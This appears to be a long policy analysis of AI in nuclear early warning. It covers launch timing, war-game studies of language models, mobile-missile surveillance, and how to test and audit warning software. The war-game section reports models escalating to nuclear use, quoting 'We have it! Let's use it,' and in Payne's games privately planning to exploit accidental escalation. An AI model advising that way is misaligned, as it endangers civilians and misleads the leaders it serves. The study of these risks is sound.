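Commanders would have to decide in advance what happens when the crew and the software disagree. For a missile launched from Russia, the warning team could report both assessments and wait for the radars. For one launched from a submarine close to the coast, there might be no time to settle the disagreement. Recording a separate judgement would also use some of the crew's time before its first report, which is only about three minutes.

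## Whether AI advice slows a crisis or speeds it up

Officers need time to check a machine's output, and some supporters of AI in nuclear warning expect it to give them more. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the British policy institute Chatham House, argues that AI can find patterns in sensor data faster than people can, which could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. Higgins, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, makes the same argument. Neither estimates how much time AI would save. Messmer also points out that there is little data from nuclear crises to train a model on, and Higgins warns that governments might rush to automate and end up with less time to decide.

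At the Federation of American Scientists roundtable in February 2026, one panellist argued that a slow response can itself calm a crisis, because diplomacy and other human channels take time and encourage restraint. Participants also warned that faster systems could make institutions more brittle if they left less time for judgement, communication and correction. The federation contrasted the panellist's view with the Pentagon's "AI-First" strategy, which treats AI adoption as a race. Strategic Command's stated plan to accelerate decision-making is a better reason to expect that officers would use any minutes AI saved to respond sooner, since a military can adopt AI quickly without wanting to launch missiles quickly.

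The panellist's argument fits a crisis that lasts for days. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, for example, the recorded meetings of President Kennedy's advisers totalled 43 hours, according to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). But after a satellite detects a launch, there is hardly any time for diplomacy, and the effect of faster analysis depends on how officers use the minutes it saves.

### Where three saved minutes could go

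Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and AI cuts the warning team's assessment from five minutes to two. The table shows three ways to use the saved time. The later steps follow Blair's schedule, with six minutes to reach and brief the president and ten minutes to send the order and launch every silo missile. The assessment times are invented (Blair allows about three minutes).

| Minutes after launch | No AI | AI, and the crew checks for three more minutes | AI, and the president gets the extra time | AI, and every step moves up |
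|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning team reports | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Briefing ends | 12 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| President must decide | 17 | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| Last silo missile leaves | 27 | 27 | 27 | 24 |
| Time the president has to decide | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 8 minutes | 5 minutes |

If software speeds up the checking of alarms, the crew could resolve more false alarms by using the time saved to keep checking. By the exponential rule in Barrett and colleagues' model, 24 per cent of false alarms remain unresolved after five minutes if officers take 3.5 minutes on average to resolve one. If the software reached that figure in two minutes and the crew passed the result straight on, 24 per cent would still be unresolved, but three more minutes of checking would cut this to 10 per cent. If the software only produced a score after two minutes, without resolving any alarms, and the crew then stopped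 checking, 56 per cent would remain unresolved.

These figures probably overstate the benefit of checking, because waiting resolves an alarm only if it produces new evidence. The crew could check for a faulty sensor or look at another satellite's view of the same spot, but the radars in Blair's schedule provide no data before minute 10.

Giving the extra time to the president helps less than the table suggests. The president would gain minutes 9 to 12, when the first radar results might only just be arriving. If the radars didn't confirm the attack until minute 15, the president would still have only two minutes after that. The extra time would be useful mainly if aides used it to reach missing advisers or to question the satellite data.

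If every step moved up by three minutes, the president would have to decide by minute 14, possibly before the radar data arrived. The new software could then make a mistaken launch more likely even if its assessments were as accurate as the old ones.

Commanders who plan to launch under attack have a reason to take the steps toward launch earlier, because they cannot be sure when the warheads will land or how long they will be able to reach the launch crews. Launching earlier would give them a margin for error on both.

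Faster assessment could also make launch under attack possible where it was not before. If assessment takes five minutes, the last silo missile cannot leave before minute 22, even if the president decides instantly. If it takes two minutes, the last missile can leave at minute 19. When an incoming missile takes 20 minutes to arrive, the faster assessment would give the president one minute to order a launch that could get every silo missile out. A false alarm about such a missile would then be more dangerous, because under the slower assessment the president could not save all the silo missiles and so had less reason to hurry.

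The three minutes therefore lower the risk only if the rules reserve them for checking. A rule might forbid a launch order before radar data arrive, or require the crew to use its full five minutes unless a missile could land sooner. Messmer and Higgins do not propose such a rule, though Higgins writes that AI should create time for decisions, not rush them. A government that gave up launch under attack would gain far more time than any software could save, if its submarines or other forces could retaliate later.

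### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

Language models could also affect the pace of a crisis by advising leaders. Researchers have studied how the models handle a crisis by having them play war games.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran 150 games with five models that are now old. In each game, one model played all eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing each country's daily actions from a list of 27 that ranged from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated by a statistically significant amount over the course of the games.

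Nuclear use varied greatly between the models. Nuclear attacks made up about 7 per cent of the actions of GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. One of its explanations for an attack included the words "We have it! Let's use it." For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, the share was about 0.2 per cent or less, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise the US president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. They then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams in the same game, with 80 games for each set-up. The players could choose from 21 actions over two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of these about as often as the experts did, with no statistically significant difference. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for nine.

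The models were more aggressive than the experts in some choices and less aggressive in others. In the first move, all three models were more likely to tell forces to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use a new AI weapon for automated targeting. Payne later described the study as finding that the models were significantly more aggressive than people, but these mixed results don't support such a strong conclusion.

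Payne's own study used much newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games, mostly against each other, as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, but did not have to follow through.

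Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. The exception was a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear use. The share of games in which a model used a nuclear weapon may be lower, because Payne seems to have counted every move at or above "limited nuclear use" on his scale, and those moves include threats to destroy cities.

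Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves. The models sometimes chose a less violent action than before, but they never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one.

The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear action, which a rule simulating accidents escalated to all-out war. The rule gave nuclear moves a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going one to three steps further than the model had chosen. Only the side that had the accident was told the escalation was accidental.

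Payne quotes several private explanations in which the models planned to exploit an accident, though they could have used their public statements to explain it. In one, Gemini wrote that an accidental escalation had made it look more willing to take risks, and that it could use this reputation to keep territory. An AI adviser that recommended exploiting a real accident, such as India's missile launch in 2022, would undermine the purpose of a hotline.

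GPT-5.2's behaviour is the most relevant evidence on the effect of time pressure. It chose limited nuclear use or a more severe move in one of six open-ended games, but in all eight games with a deadline. It won none of the open-ended games against other models and 75 per cent of the games with a deadline.

### What the games rewarded

Payne's scoring rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats to destroy cities had their full effect only if either side had used a nuclear weapon. Payne's rules list no separate penalty for civilian deaths. The models did not receive the numbers behind the options, but they did receive information about who was gaining territory, so their escalation may partly reflect learning how to win.

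Some of the prompts encouraged escalation too. Gemini chose all-out war in a scenario where Payne had told the models that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced total annihilation. In another scenario, he told them that appearing weak would make their allies defect, which gave them a good reason not to make concessions. People who believed these prompts might also have escalated, and Payne had no human players for comparison.

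Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully isolate the effect of deadlines, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, including an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government. But in one deadline scenario the sides were competing for mineral deposits, and GPT-5.2 still reached at least limited nuclear use in both of its games. This suggests the deadline had some effect of its own.

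But the deadline in these games was the turn on which a loss became final, and Payne did not give the models less time to reason as it approached. His results are some evidence that a model may favour more extreme action when it is about to lose, but they do not show how it would perform with two minutes to assess a missile warning.

The games also provide little evidence about false alarms, because in both Payne's games and those of Rivera and colleagues, the models learned after each turn what the other countries had done. A president who receives a missile warning may not know whether the other side has done anything.

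The people to whom AI models are compared are not always peaceful themselves. Rivera and colleagues write that human players in similar games tend to be more cautious, and Lamparth and colleagues note that earlier US military games had more nuclear use when computer models replaced people. But GPT-3.5 closely matched the experts on most actions, which suggests that some model behavior that looks alarming is also common among human players. Payne adds that luck may partly explain why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945, so that record does not prove that human restraint would hold in a worse crisis.

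### Instructions that reduced escalation

Small changes to the instructions can make a model much less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with limited safety training. They ran ten games for each change. Some changes added fewer than 50 words to the prompt, while others lowered the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is.

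| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to balance its goals against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Telling the model about the dangers of escalation did little, but asking it to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by more than half. The countries took about six nuclear actions across the ten games when nothing was changed, and none when the model got the de-escalation instruction.

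Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that the escalation in these games was not a fixed property of the model. But ten games without a nuclear action show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that such actions would occur in fewer than about one game in four. The countries still escalated over the 14 days, though less than before. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether countries achieved their goals, so some of the improvement could have come from countries giving in too easily.

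Instructions can also have the opposite effect. Lamparth and colleagues added the president's three priorities to the briefing. The first was to protect American service members, and the last was to avoid escalating the crisis. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less likely to choose to hold fire unless fired upon. The first priority may explain the change. An official who wrote similar instructions for an AI adviser might not expect them to make its advice more aggressive.

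Training seems to help too. GPT-4 launched no nuclear attacks in games where GPT-4-Base launched about 20 per game, although the two models may have differed in other ways. Payne suspects that training also explains why GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games and never deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 lost that caution in games with deadlines, so a developer would need to test a model under several kinds of pressure before relying on it.

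None of these four studies gave a human player an AI adviser, so they cannot show whether a model's advice would make a leader more cautious or more aggressive. A leader might ignore an aggressive recommendation, or use a cautious one to resist pressure from generals.

### Summaries, options and recommendations

An AI adviser could summarise information or list options without recommending one. Long, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, described a progression of decision aids in which recommending a course of action is the last step. The effects of an error would depend on which of these tasks the software performed.

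A summary affects what a leader believes is happening. Suppose one satellite reports a launch, a second satellite with a clear view detects nothing, and the radars have not yet reported. A summary that left out the second satellite could lead directly to mistaken use. An officer could catch this error by using the reading time the software saved to check the summary against the original reports. Long asks whether getting information without a staff officer would change a decision. It might, because an officer who brings a report can also mention that something in it looks wrong.

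A summary that includes a forecast is harder to check. In one of Payne's games, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often threatened more than it carried out, and predicted an all-out conventional attack. On that turn, GPT-5.2 instead chose several nuclear strikes. The forecast was wrong even if every fact about GPT-5.2's past behaviour was right.

A president whose briefing lists four ways to retaliate but not the option to wait may overlook waiting, even if every fact in the briefing is correct. Researchers wrote the options for all these war games. Payne's models never chose a concession even though eight were available, so a model that wrote its own list might leave concessions out or put them last. Officials could reduce this danger by deciding in advance that every list must include certain options, such as waiting for the radars or calling the other government.

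AI could also create more work during a crisis by producing new options quickly. Long thinks it could help planners develop options they had not prepared in advance, but he warns that this might cause problems for decision-making if the rest of the command system could not keep up. A president with five minutes to decide might be better off with three familiar options than with ten new ones.

A recommendation also depends on how the software weighs the possible outcomes. For the invented crisis alarm that was 71 per cent likely to be real, the software would recommend waiting if it treated a mistaken launch as ten times worse than failing to launch during a real attack, but on the same evidence it would recommend launching if it treated a mistaken launch as only twice as bad. The president could not tell from the recommendation alone which weighting the software had used.

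The war games are most relevant to software that makes recommendations, because the models in them had to choose actions. The games give little reason to think that a model could replace a group of human advisers. When Lamparth and colleagues had models simulate a team's discussion, the simulated players maintained what the researchers called a "farcical harmony". Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the results.

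An AI recommendation could save more time than a summary, but partly by shortening the president's own deliberation, which is the time Messmer and Higgins want AI to protect. Automation bias would make the problem worse if a tired or frightened leader accepted the recommendation without asking for the evidence behind it.

American policy does not clearly separate these uses. Pranay Vaddi told ChinaTalk that the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" seems to cover advice, but an officer who simply read an AI recommendation aloud might satisfy the requirement. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official in the same discussion, wants AI throughout nuclear command, control and communications but would leave the decision to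 use the weapons to the president. His position leaves open whether software could recommend a launch, as long as the president gave the order.

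## Whether one state's better monitoring makes its rival less safe

McGuire also told ChinaTalk that AI would be "hugely beneficial" to American early warning. Even if he is right, the total risk of mistaken use could rise if the same software made Russia, China or North Korea fear losing its nuclear forces in a first strike.

Suppose two rivals each have a 0.5 per cent chance a year of launching by mistake, and AI halves the first state's chance to 0.25 per cent. If the second state responds by keeping its forces readier to fire, and its own chance rises to 0.75 per cent, the gain disappears. A smaller proportional rise would cancel the gain if the second state started with more of the risk. If the chances were 0.2 and 0.8 per cent, halving the first would lower the total risk by 0.1 percentage points, and the second would have to rise by only an eighth to cancel that.

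### How warning turns into targeting

Infrared warning satellites detect a missile's hot exhaust, so they cannot find a parked launcher. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, distinguish them from satellites that take photographs, make radar images or pick up radio signals, which militaries use to locate nuclear forces. Software that only helped crews tell exhaust plumes from glare would therefore give a rival little reason to worry.

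The overlap begins when software also judges whether an attack is coming. Long's proposal to add intelligence on a rival's readiness would involve this overlap, because a program cannot detect that Russia's mobile missiles are still in their garages unless it can find the garages and recognise the launchers. American research has already combined warning and targeting. *Pentagon's secret AI programs thwart nuclear missile strikes* (The Japan Times, 2018) reports that US officials told Reuters about secret programmes to help anticipate the launch of a nuclear-capable missile, and to track and target mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere.

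A state that fears a disarming strike can respond in several ways, each of which makes sense for its own defence.

| Response | What the state gains | What it adds to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Disperse missiles, bombers and submarines | Its forces are harder to find | Crews move and handle more live weapons, and the movement looks like preparation for an attack |
| Delegate launch authority | Its forces can retaliate if the leaders are dead | More people can launch without orders or on a false belief |
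| Plan to launch under attack | Its missiles leave before the warheads land | A false alarm can lead to a launch |

Even intermittent surveillance of a rival can cause this. Fetter and Sankaran point out that if a state can see its rival preparing to disperse its launchers, it may be tempted to strike before they leave their bases. The rival then has a reason to disperse earlier, at a smaller sign of trouble. The state watching sees the launchers move and thinks an attack is more likely, which makes any false alarm more convincing. In the invented crisis used earlier, raising the estimated chance of attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 raised the estimated chance that an alarm was real from 71 to 96 per cent.

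This mechanism has some historical support. The Soviet Union built Perimetr because it feared an attack that killed its leaders. If the system detected a nuclear explosion and could not contact the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a lower-level official in a bunker (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025, *Out of the Loop*). In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) repeats the view he took with colleagues in 2019 that states unsure of their ability to retaliate will take more risks with automation. He acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence to test such claims.

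### Whether AI can find mobile missiles and submarines

FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reports that the United States, China and Russia are all sharply increasing their spending on finding mobile missiles, and predicts more dangerous crises and arms races as a result.

Satellite cameras are a modest threat because they need daylight and fairly clear skies, which limits them to about 30 per cent of hours over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of weather at four American bomber and submarine bases and found that a satellite could have photographed all four at once less than 1 per cent of the time.

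Radar works at night and through cloud, and radar satellites have become much cheaper. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office put the cost of designing and building 21 military radar satellites at $33–46 billion. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small ones for $5–10 million each. These cover far less ground, but Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of them could keep the whole Earth under watch. Building 1,000 at that cost would take $5–10 billion, not including launch.

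A person or program would then have to recognise the launchers in the images. Suppose a country hides 100 launchers among 200,000 similar trucks, and a classifier recognises 99 per cent of the launchers but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the trucks. It would flag about 2,100 vehicles, of which only 99 would be launchers. In War on the Rocks, Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson added that there are few images of launchers to train such a classifier on.

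Even a good tracker would struggle to find every launcher. If an attacker had an independent 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each of 100 launchers, five would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be about 0.6 per cent. The launchers could also move while the attacker's weapons were on their way. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* notes that an attacker would have to destroy the submarines and stop any launch on warning at the same time.

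Two attacks in 2025 have made planners less comfortable. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes how Israel hunted Iran's mobile launchers and Ukraine used drones hidden in trucks to hit Russian bombers. Israel claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force. The strikes sharply reduced Iran's missile attacks on Israel, but two-thirds of the launchers survived, and in a nuclear war even a few surviving missiles could destroy cities. CSIS credits years of intelligence work and smuggled drones, and does not estimate how much AI contributed.

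Submarines remain much harder to find. A shallow, fast submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a submarine travelling at five knots at a depth of 100 metres raises no detectable waves. Horowitz considers a network of seabed sensors and underwater drones at narrow passages, but he expects limited battery power and poor underwater communication to make real-time tracking difficult.

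An attacker might also wrongly believe that its AI can find everything. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles that did well until testers changed the viewing angle and the number of missiles. It was then right 25 per cent of the time, although its own estimate was 90 per cent. A government that believed the 90 per cent figure might take risks in a crisis that it would otherwise avoid, and its rival, believing the same figure, might needlessly put its forces on alert.

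### Geist's argument that AI favours the hider

Edward Geist's *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023) makes the fullest case that AI will help deception more than detection. Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that collecting more data will not let a state see everything its rival does.

Lin's (2025) review of *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* explains two of the book's reasons. First, sensor data may be wrong or deliberately false. Analysts need a theory of which data to ignore, and more data of the same doubtful quality will not supply one. Second, the computing needed to fit all the data together grows faster than the data. For example, if 20 similar trucks appear in each of two images, there are about 2.4 quintillion ways to match them.

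The computing argument is the weaker of the two because efficient methods can find a good match for the trucks without trying every possibility. Lin acknowledges that the mathematical limits apply to the worst cases and that an approximate answer may be good enough.

Deception is a more serious obstacle. A state knows its own forces better than its rival does, and can test its tricks on a simulation of the rival's sensors. Fetter and Sankaran report that the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked exactly like an ordinary heavy lorry, and that a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one. *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review (Karadeniz 2025), describes Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which would combine deepfakes, false signals and radar deception. According to Shaw and colleagues, Geist thinks Russia is already adapting its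 weapons purchases to a world in which planting false data is easier than detecting it.

Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who argue that the prospect of a rival developing superintelligent AI could create openings for a disarming strike. Their argument is about future systems, so the failures of present ones do not refute it. For existing technology, the evidence better supports Geist's side.

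But even if Geist is right, leaders may not feel safe. A state cannot tell whether its decoys have worked, because a rival that had seen through them would keep quiet about it. Deception could also affect warning systems. If planting false data becomes easier than detecting it, the intelligence reports that a data-fusion program uses to judge an alarm will become less trustworthy.

### Stopping missiles before launch

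American officials use the phrase "left of launch" for ways of stopping a missile before it leaves the ground, including cyberattacks, sabotage and pre-emptive strikes. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* claims that the US military is increasingly building AI into systems that predict nuclear launches and identify targets it could attack to prevent them. The magazine bases this on government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements.

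The New Republic's main example is Rhombus, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract for AI that supports strategic decisions. The magazine reports that Rhombus's software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 and that 78 per cent were accurate. That rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the software predicted and how often a simple guess would have been right. The magazine also cites a trade publication's report that Rhombus tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government, and infers that the software could support left-of-launch operations. These facts show that there is a market for such predictions, but not that any strike plan relies on them.

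In a more reassuring example, Rhombus officials told Politico that they had helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that observers could have mistaken for nuclear escalation. The company has an obvious interest in this story, and The New Republic cites no independent confirmation. But the account is plausible, and it illustrates how closely watching a rival's bases can prevent a false belief as well as help plan an attack.

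Left-of-launch plans could also make ordinary faults more dangerous. A state that expects hackers to disable its missiles before an attack may mistake a broken communication link for the start of one. Better American prediction would not prevent that mistake, because North Korean or Chinese officers would have to recognise the fault themselves.

### Where warning is thin

Better warning could reassure a state whose warning sensors are poor. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) wrote in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that Russia's warning radars and satellites were breaking down and that this raised the risk of accidental nuclear war. The Cato Institute's *Reducing Common Danger* argued that working satellites had reassured Russian leaders during the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995, and that the United States should help Russia restore them. These accounts describe Russia's network about 25 years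 ago, but their reasoning applies to any state with few sensors.

A state needs good warning before it can plan to launch under attack. Podvig calls an early-warning system "absolutely necessary" for that posture. The effect of better warning therefore depends on what a state already plans to do.

| State | Publicly known | Probable effect of better warning |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Putin described a launch-on-warning doctrine in 2022 | Fewer false alarms under an existing plan |
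| China | Three warning satellites, and work on firing before impact | Fewer false alarms, but a new plan becomes practical |
| India and Pakistan | Very little about warning | Probably small for missile alarms, since flights are so short |
| North Korea | Very little about warning, but the US has worked on tracking its launchers | Less fear of surprise, if it trusts the system |

The case for better monitoring is clearest for Russia. Fetter and Sankaran quote Putin as saying that Russia would launch hundreds of missiles when its warning system signalled an attack. If a state will launch on warning anyway, more accurate warnings make everyone safer.

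China is harder to judge. Using a model by the researcher Wu Riqiang, CSIS calculates that none of China's silos would survive an American nuclear strike today, and very few of its mobile missiles would survive one in peacetime. If China were on high alert in the 2030s, up to 22 mobile launchers might survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads. Such vulnerability gives China strong reasons to disperse early in a crisis and to fire its silo missiles before they are hit. CSIS also judges that even China's new submarine-launched missile could not reach most of the United States from protected waters. Better warning would make the silos more useful but would also expose China to false alarms it could previously ignore safely.

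CSIS thinks an American strike on China's silos would be very difficult. It would use up warheads the United States needs to deter Russia, and many conventional weapons could not reach the silos. Chinese leaders may be more afraid of one than they need to be, though they would have to be very confident of that before relaxing.

Horowitz suggests that a sense of vulnerability could make automation more tempting to Pakistan and North Korea. Better warning might reduce that temptation, but AI alone cannot provide it, because software that fuses data needs satellites and radars to supply the data. The states that most need reassurance have the least data, so they would probably gain more from new sensors, or from someone else's data, than from AI.

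### The joint warning centre that never opened

In September 1999 the United States and Russia agreed that Russian officers would sit with Americans at a temporary centre in Colorado over the New Year, in case the Y2K computer bug caused false warnings. American officials were to give the Russians missile-warning information, according to Energy Daily's *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data* (1999).

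The centre worked well enough for the two presidents to agree on 4 June 2000 to set up a permanent one in Moscow. Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000) reported that it would cost $7 million, occupy a renovated schoolhouse and be ready by June 2001. Each country would supply data on missile and space launches, eventually including launches by other countries, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC)*. The new centre would also keep each side's advance launch notices, which could have helped with an alarm like the one in 1995.

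The joint U.S.-Russian missile warning center never opened. Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold* cites Admiral James Ellis, who blamed unresolved issues including cost-sharing and liability. These are ordinary obstacles and the project was cheap, which suggests that neither government made it a priority.

The centre would also have had limits. Cole (2000), in *Strategic Weapons*, noted that neither country would reveal which sensor had produced its data, and that either might degrade the data to protect secrets. In a crisis, a report from Washington that it had launched nothing would do little to reassure Moscow, because Washington would send the same report if it were attacking. Shared data would be more persuasive about a third country's launch, or about a routine test that both sides had expected for days.

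### Which monitoring a state could keep apart from targeting

Launch data are relatively safe to share because they reveal little about where unfired missiles are. For the same reason, AI tools that only detect launches should worry a rival least.

| Monitoring | Value for warning | Value for targeting | Separable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in a state's own sensors | Exposes false alarms | None | Yes |
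| Launch notices | Explain expected launches | Almost none | Yes |
| Infrared and radar data on missiles in flight | Detect and confirm an attack | Show where a missile came from, after it has left | Largely |
| Images of bases | Show whether forces are getting ready | Show where to strike | Partly |
| Live tracking of launchers and submarines | Shows forces dispersing | Gives their current positions | No |

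Detecting faults and comparing signals with the signatures of past launches are therefore the easiest uses of AI to defend. Adding intelligence on a rival's readiness is the hardest to defend, although supporters value it as evidence of intent. A rival may also benefit from being watched. Fetter and Sankaran note that surveillance helps states check compliance with arms-control agreements and makes them less likely to assume the worst about each other's forces.

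A state could limit the overlap by giving warning officers old or summarised information. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour for six hours could be anywhere within 240 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 180,000 square kilometres, though roads would narrow the search. A six-hour-old count of launchers outside their bases would still help an officer judge whether a rival was preparing for war, but it would be little use for hitting launchers that had moved. The fixed bases would remain exposed.

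The rival could not easily confirm the delay. The newest images would still be on the other state's computers, and targeting staff could use them even if warning officers never saw them.

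## Tests and rules that could show whether a system lowers risk

A government that runs warning software could settle several of the disputes over AI before relying on it, because it has the sensor recordings, the trained crews and the authority to experiment. Outsiders can check very little about how the software performs, and a rival cannot check what a state does with its satellite images.

### What would change people's minds

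The case for using AI in early warning would be weaker if a program passed on false alarms that the existing system had dismissed, or if it reduced false alarms only by discarding warnings of real launches. It would also be a concern if the program did well when tested alone but crews using it believed a larger share of the remaining false alarms.

Critics should worry less if a program, left unchanged, ran alongside the existing system for years and dismissed the few convincing false alarms that now reach a conference, without missing more launches than that system does. Dumbacher's conditional ban already allows for new evidence.

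Specialists who would limit AI to maintenance could be wrong in two ways. A barcode scanner might prevent as many handling errors as AI does, which would leave little reason to use AI even for maintenance. Or crews might make fewer of both kinds of error with AI, which would weaken the case for keeping it out of warning systems.

A trial could not show how a program would handle a large attack or how a rival would respond to it. The trial would also need an agreed measure of success. The Federation of American Scientists reported in 2025 that the United States had no known guidance or metrics for judging proposals to add AI to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), or for comparing AI with alternatives such as changing doctrine.

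### A trial that cannot affect a launch

The safest way to begin is to run the AI on a copy of the live sensor data and store its results where no crew can see them. The test computer should never be able to send data back to the live system, to avoid repeating the false alarm of November 1979.

Engineers would then compare the two systems event by event. Suppose that in one year the existing system passes 20 false alarms to the next stage and the AI passes 12. The AI dismisses 11 of the original 20 but adds three of its own, so the systems disagree on 14 events. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either system, and 11 or more would favour the AI only about 3 per cent of the time. One year could therefore provide fairly good evidence that the AI was better at dismissing false alarms. Using the rule of three to show that its false-alarm rate was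 very low would still take far longer.

The three new false alarms would need the closest study, because crews have had years to learn the existing system's mistakes but would be seeing these for the first time.

The same trial could count missed launches, because radar data and public announcements usually confirm launches afterwards. If the AI missed none of 2,000 real launches, its miss rate for launches of those kinds would probably be below 0.15 per cent.

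**Replaying past false alarms** would test the program on events that worried people at the time. Engineers would have to keep those alarms out of the training data, or the program might have memorised them. They would also have to feed in the data at its original speed, so that the program had only what officers had at each minute. By Harold Brown's account, officers needed less than six minutes to reject the alarm of November 1979, so a program that took seven would not have helped. The older records have gaps, and engineers would need to adapt them to the format of current sensors.

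**Inserting faults** would show how the program behaves when something else breaks. On the test copy, engineers could freeze a sensor, set a clock wrong, corrupt a missile count or plant a false intelligence report. They should also combine faults, since critics worry most about failures that interact. Even if the American system had only 250 components and each could fail in only one way, there would be 31,125 pairs of faults and about 2.6 million sets of three. A computer could run all the pairs, but nobody could observe a crew's response to each one.

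Testing crews and AI together therefore requires a smaller set of well-chosen cases. In *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists recommends testing under conditions as close as possible to real use, including with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Each crew would judge some cases with the AI and some without it, in random order and on separate equipment. The cases would have to include real launches, or crews would learn that every alarm in the exercise was false.

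Such a test is feasible but would have to be fairly large. Suppose crews accept 8 per cent of false alarms as real without AI and 4 per cent with it. Researchers would need about 550 false alarms in each condition to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Fifty crews would be enough if each judged 11 false alarms with the AI and 11 without. The number needed would be somewhat higher in practice, because judgements made by the same crew tend to be similar.

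### Deciding in advance when to stop

An office that has paid for a program will be tempted to keep testing until the results look good. If a useless program has a 5 per cent chance of passing each check, an office that checks the results five times and stops at the first pass will approve it more than 10 per cent of the time. Officials should therefore decide before the trial how long it will run and what results would end it early.

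| Test | Example of a result that should stop deployment |
|---|---|
| AI beside the existing system | The AI discards a real launch that the existing system reported |
| Replay of past false alarms | The AI is more confident of an attack than officers were |
| Inserted faults | One fault makes satellites and radars appear to agree on an attack |
| Crews with AI | Crews accept more false alarms, or dismiss more real launches, than they do without it |

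A strict rule of this kind would sometimes reject a program that was better overall, such as an AI that missed one real launch but caught three that the existing system missed. Officials could allow such trade-offs, provided they wrote down the acceptable numbers before seeing any results. Someone who neither built nor ordered the software should make the final decision.

### What secrecy hides

Outsiders do not know how many ambiguous events American crews now handle, how strictly the government tests its software, or which warning components contain AI. Official statements help only a little. In his 2026 speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball quotes the head of Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". The commander was describing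 the analysis of large data streams, but the quotation does not show whether these include missile warnings.

Some of this secrecy is justified, since an attacker who knew which tracks a filter discards could exploit that. But a government could publish its test plan and stopping rule without revealing the results. It could also publish the yearly number of threat assessment conferences, as was done with NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983.

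In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball proposes that military officials report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and that independent auditors check that use. Auditors with security clearances could examine the classified results and publish only their conclusion. That might reassure legislators, but a foreign government would have less reason to trust the conclusion. Operators could replace the audited software soon after the auditors left, and satellites would not detect the change.

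### Who would do the checking

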